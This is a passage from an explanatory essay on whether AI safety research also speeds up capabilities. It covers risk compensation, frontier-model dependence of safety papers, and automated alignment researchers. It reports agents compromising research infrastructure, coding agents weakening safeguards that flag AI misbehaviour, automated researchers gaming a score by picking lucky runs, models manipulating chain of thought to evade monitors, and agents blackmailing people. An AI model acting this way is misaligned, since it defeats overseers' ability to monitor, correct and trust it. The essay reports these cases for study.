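C is just as uncertain. The estimate's author expected it to rise as the rest of the world began to prepare for advanced AI, because a month of delay would then give more people time to do useful work. If Christiano's recent warning is right, there may be few months left, and each could be very valuable. If C is 50, the original range becomes 5% to 50%, before counting any founders.

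An average is also a poor guide to any particular project. A detector of unfamiliar situations might well have a B of 10% or less. Efficient exploration was designed to make training faster, so its B could be close to that of direct capability research. The calculation also assumes that safety research improves safety, and a project that doesn't has no benefit to offset even a small externality.

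### A negative alignment tax

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra work, delay or loss of performance that can come with making a system safe. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, for example, the model became worse at some standard tests of translation and question answering. Mixing ordinary training text back in recovered most of the loss, but not all. In other cases, alignment training has improved test results, which makes the tax negative.

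In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), Cameron Berg and colleagues argue that researchers should look for more methods of this kind. They reason that AI companies are racing ahead whatever safety researchers do, and are much more likely to adopt a safety method that also makes systems more useful than one that makes them worse. In the essay's reported survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that the field should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

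The survey shows that avoiding externalities is a minority position, at least among people whose own work might break a rule requiring it, but not that the majority is right.

One critic of the essay objected that a method can make each system better behaved and still make the world worse. Someone could use RLHF to train an AI to remove spam from a website or to write spam that people fall for, and the second is probably easier. The essay's defenders replied that without such training, chatbots would tell anyone how to make anthrax. Both points are reasonable. RLHF has made the best-known chatbots safer to use, but it is also useful to people who want to train models for other purposes.

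In some experiments, uncertainty methods only slightly reduce agents' helpfulness. In the one on quitting risky tasks, for example, clear instructions raised agents' safety scores and hardly lowered their helpfulness. Methods that prevent mistakes that hurt the customer, such as sending Bitcoin to the wrong address, should make agents more helpful.

Customers have less reason to pay for caution that protects other people. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a profitable trade breaks the law, or whether a chemical it is designing could be a poison. Stopping to ask delays the customer, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. A company that sells agents could set them to ask readily when its customers would bear the loss and rarely otherwise. A negative alignment tax therefore gets the caution that protects customers adopted quickly, but it may leave out the caution that matters most for preventing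 large disasters. This is Nielsen's objection applied to how readily an agent asks.

### Safer systems and riskier use

People may also respond to a safer system by taking more risks with it. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, he found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence seems especially strong for NASCAR racing. The same essay suggests that RLHF may have had this effect by making AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

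A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer chooses how capable a system to release. A system with capability c earns the developer c if all goes well. The chance of a disaster is c / s, where s measures the quality of the available safety methods, and a disaster loses the developer 80. The developer chooses c to make this as large as possible:

c × (1 − c / s) − 80 × c / s

The best choice is c = (s − 80) / 2. If better methods then raise s from 100 to 200, the results are:

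| | Capability released | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety methods (s = 100) | 10 | 10% |
| Better methods (s = 200), developer free to choose | 60 | 30% |
| Better methods (s = 200), nothing above 10 possible yet | 10 | 5% |

In the second row, safety methods are twice as good, but the chance of disaster has tripled. The developer is still better off on average because the larger profits outweigh the larger risk, while everyone else faces three times the danger. In the third row, the developer wants to release something more capable but doesn't know how to build it, so better safety methods halve the risk.

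Other assumptions would give other numbers, but the contrast between the last two rows matters. Risk compensation can happen only if a developer was holding back for safety. *Notes on risk compensation* guessed that concern about safety was not yet restraining developers much, but might do so once they could build systems with enormous benefits and risks. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he said that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (reported by Gibbs, 2026, in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). If developers are already moving nearly as fast as they can, they have little caution left to give up, and better safety methods should mostly reduce the risk.

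Competition between developers can affect whether safety research makes AI safer. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* presents a formal model of several developers racing to build a new technology. A safety breakthrough in this model can fail to make anyone's system safer, in part because of risk compensation, where developers respond to better safety by taking more risks. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers who divide their resources between safety and performance. In that model, competition encourages them to take more risk, and a monopoly is better for safety. Both models show what could happen under their assumptions, but not how far real AI companies behave this way.

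Plaut hopes that uncertainty-aware agents that ask for help will let one person supervise many of them, so some risk compensation is intended. If asking for help halves each agent's rate of harmful mistakes, and a company responds by running ten times as many agents, the total number of harmful mistakes rises fivefold. The agents also do ten times as much useful work, which may justify the additional harm when the mistakes are small, but does not when a single mistake can be catastrophic.

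### When only some developers are careful

The benefit also depends on how many developers use a method to make their systems more cautious. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. Now suppose research produces better uncertainty estimates. Developers who use them for both exploration and caution cut their risk to 0.1%, while those who use them only for exploration get more capable systems and their risk rises to 3%.

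If nine of the ten developers adopt both uses, the total risk falls to 3.9%, and the one careless developer accounts for about three-quarters of it. If only five do, the total rises to 14.6%, and the world would have been safer without the research. These numbers are invented, but developers do have uneven incentives to adopt the two uses. Nearly every developer has a reason to adopt exploration because it saves them money. The commercial case for caution is weaker where it mainly protects outsiders.

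Some safety research may reduce the number of careless developers. A comment on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that the greatest danger comes from whichever developer most underestimates the risk, because that developer will continue when the others stop. Research that helps developers agree on how large the danger is would therefore help even if they offset every other safety gain by taking more risks. Reliably measuring how often agents fail without noticing would be research of this kind, and would do little to make the agents more capable.

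## Does safety research need more capable AI?

If safety researchers need the most capable models to do their work, then making AI safer requires accepting some faster capability progress. The companies that build those models have often argued this. Their critics answer that most safety research can be done on older models, or without any model, and that the argument suits companies that profit from building bigger systems.

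### The case for studying the newest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons for doing safety research on "frontier" models, the most capable ones at a given time. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. Researchers also have to learn how models and methods change with scale. Finally, if large models turn out to be dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on them could provide convincing evidence.

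Anthropic admitted that this forces a difficult trade-off. Research done for safety might hasten the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to rise.

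Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, because safety research could depend on new models and still fall further behind them. A simple formula shows how the two claims fit together:

safety progress per year = a + b × capability progress per year

Here a is the safety progress that needs no new models, and b is the extra safety progress that each unit of capability makes possible. If a is 2 and b is 0.3, then:

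| Capability progress per year | Safety progress per year | Years until capability has risen by 100 | Safety progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 20 | 70 |

Halving the pace of AI development slows safety research, but researchers still make more safety progress before AI reaches any given level of capability. This holds if a is above zero, every developer slows down, and safety researchers keep working. So even if Anthropic is right that frontier models help safety research, building them faster doesn't necessarily make people safer. That depends largely on how much safety work can be done without them.

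### What the companies say in 2026

Both companies still expect to study and build more capable models, but OpenAI now writes more openly about the danger of going too fast. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) says the case for continuing is circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

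Pachocki also described how capability progress can damage safety research. Companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Newer models can manipulate this text, and sometimes they complete complex tasks without writing any. A safety method that worked on last year's model may therefore stop working on this year's. This lowers b in the formula above and could even make it negative.

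OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day, says the company "cannot assume" alignment will keep pace. Similarly, Anthropic expects capabilities to improve rapidly and says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness, including on alignment.

Anthropic's fourth reason now also figures in arguments about when to stop developing AI. In 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggested that empirical safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. This gives researchers a reason to study existing frontier models closely, but not to build new ones.

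### What 521 pieces of safety research needed

A 2026 analysis tested the claim against the published record. Its author collected 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, score how far each one's main result depended on capable AI. Using a frontier model was not enough for the top score. The result had to be one that researchers could not have established without it. The language model could score 477 of the 521:

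| Score | What the main result needed | All scored work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

The scoring was strict. A well-known study of blackmail by AI agents scored only 3, even though it included some of the best models of its time, because models behind the frontier also blackmailed people. OpenAI's work on training a model to reason about its safety rules scored 4 because the experiments relied on o1, which was then at the frontier.

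The need for capable models varied a good deal by subject. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Among papers that evaluate models, 62.5% scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring models that may be untrustworthy had the highest share of work that depended on frontier models, at 8.9%. This makes sense, because a very weak model can do little to evade its monitors.

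The companies' safety papers relied more on capability than other safety papers did, but mostly in the sense that stronger models helped. Only 6.1% of the companies' papers scored 4.

### How far to trust the study

The low figure for frontier dependence seems fairly robust to changes in the scoring. When the author reran the scoring on 100 papers with instructions that made high scores easier to get, only 5% scored 4. The line between 2 and 3 is much less certain. The author scored ten papers by hand and disagreed with the language model on five, always over whether a paper was a 2 or a 3. The language model usually gave the higher score, so the share of work that stronger models helped may be an overestimate.

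Citations are also a poor measure of importance because they favour some fields and venues over others. The 7.3% in the most-cited quarter is just seven papers, and one of those could matter more than a hundred others. The dataset also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, which probably depends most on frontier models. Researchers outside those companies mostly publish what they can test on the models available to them, so some of the low scores may reflect a lack of access.

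Another limitation is that the study compared each paper with the best models of its own time, so a 2025 paper could count as independent of the frontier while using a model that nobody could have built in 2020. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to about 61% in 2023, after capable chatbots became available, and then hardly changed. Safety researchers apparently benefited from that advance in capability, though they rarely needed the very latest model.

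For these reasons, the record can't show what a pause would have done. A pause in 2019 would have left researchers without chatbots to study. If development paused now, they would still have every model built so far, and the study suggests they would have plenty to do, though evaluation and monitoring would probably slow more than theory.

OpenAI has described a small-scale example of what happens to computing power during a partial slowdown. In July 2026, after its agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, stricter security rules for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, cut the computing power used for Astra-class models in the analysed reinforcement-learning work by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. If the largest models were paused,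 the spare computing power would not go to safety research unless someone directed it there.

### Where research on uncertainty fits

On the study's scale, the theorems about mentors, pessimistic agents and guardrails would score 1, because mathematicians could prove them without training anything. The CoinRun experiments and the tests of reward-model ensembles would score 2. They used small models but still revealed two of the most important problems: an agent may never learn to detect the thing it should be unsure about, and several models may make the same mistake.

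Tests of confidence on long tasks needed more capable AI, because an agent has to be able to carry out dozens of web searches before anyone can measure how its confidence changes along the way. Even so, Li and colleagues found the pattern using models with publicly available weights, so their study would probably score 3 at most.

Safety research can be limited by access to models as well as by their capability. The study that found o3 became more inclined to please its grader relied on versions of the model saved during training, which only OpenAI could provide. o3 was no longer a frontier model when the study appeared in July 2026, so a company could have supported this research without building anything new.

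Researchers could also gather much of the missing evidence with existing models. Nobody has yet tested directly whether better uncertainty estimates make an agent do less harm. Today's agents are already capable enough to cause harm, so they could be used for that experiment. Later models would need the same test, because greater capability doesn't guarantee better calibration.

### Which research will AI speed up first?

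Capable AI might also help safety by doing the research. OpenAI's September report points out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. But it could equally work on capabilities, so it matters which kind of research AI speeds up first. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster in 2030 but safety research ten times faster only in 2032. For two years, systems would become more powerful much faster than before, while safety work continued at about the same pace. If the order were reversed, researchers might solve important safety problems before they became urgent.

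One forecaster spent about a week estimating the order. He rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how easy it is to check results, how much the work needs new ideas and whether it is short of computing power. He combined his ratings with those of three chatbots. Higher numbers mean that AI should speed up an area sooner:

| Research area | Ease of checking results | Overall rating |
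|---|---|---|
| Software that helps models act as agents | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Training and running models more efficiently | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Better pretraining algorithms | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Across all ten areas, capability research had an average rating of 6.5 and safety research 5.2. Almost the whole gap comes from how easy the results are to check. It is easy to confirm that a program trains a model in half the time, while a new theory of alignment may take years to assess. Safety research gets a large advantage in the ratings from needing less computing power, but smaller disadvantages cancel this out, such as weaker commercial incentives and the chance that a misaligned AI would sabotage the research.

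The ratings are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on how the factors are weighted. One critic argued that capability research will become harder to check. A company may have to wait a month to find out whether a new model is better at month-long projects, while much safety work can use tasks that take minutes or hours. Another suggested that safety research can sometimes make good use of mediocre work. Researchers can test a monitor on thousands of clumsy attempts to hide a flaw in a program, but they would gain little from thousands of mediocre ideas about pretraining.

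### How much research agents already do

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

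These figures give only limited support to the idea that AI will first take over the tasks that are easiest to check. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, which is useful for both safety and capabilities. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, even though it is usually easy to check whether such code works and how fast it runs.

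Some evidence also suggests that AI has begun to speed up capability research as a whole. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

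Safety and alignment had the largest absolute increase in effort of any research area at OpenAI between January and September, with measured contributions rising by 77%. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, transfers and the response to the July incident. Managers' decisions can therefore change the balance between safety and capability research, regardless of which kind of work AI can do most easily.

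### Can AI do safety research?

Models already help build their successors, and in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models could help alignment researchers as much. In a first attempt, described in *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton built an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias in other models with little human help.

The most informative experiment so far is by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. As a stand-in for this problem, the researchers used a small language model to teach a larger one. The small model's labels contain mistakes, and the aim is for the student to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is:

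gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 means the student is right about 65% of the time, and 0.97 means about 79%.

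The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, while the people only tuned old ones. The agents also did much better when people gave each of them a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas.

The results only partly carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also gamed the score. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them score well without solving the problem of supervision. They also reran methods with different random starting points and picked the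 luckiest run. Only an extremely tight limit on how often they could submit answers stopped this.

In a later study, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Claude found fixes for all ten kinds of misbehaviour tested without making the models less capable. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had deceived people in 40% of test cases, Claude's fix would reduce that to 6% and the human fix to 32%.

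These experiments show that AI can already speed up safety research where a program can score the result. This is consistent with the forecast, which put alignment theory, the hardest area to check, last. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. This is a serious limitation, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a test would also pass a test for deception. Automated researchers need supervision too. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

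Automated safety research also changes the argument for building more capable models. It requires models that can do the research, and current models already can for well-defined problems. A company could stop at that level and use many copies of its current model for safety research instead of building the next one.

Automating research may help with using uncertainty for exploration more than with using it for caution. An AI researcher working on exploration can count how many labels a method saves and try again the same day. Caution is harder to measure because the mistakes that matter are rare. To be 95% confident that a cautious agent makes a fatal mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, researchers would need to run about 30,000 realistic tests with no fatal mistakes.
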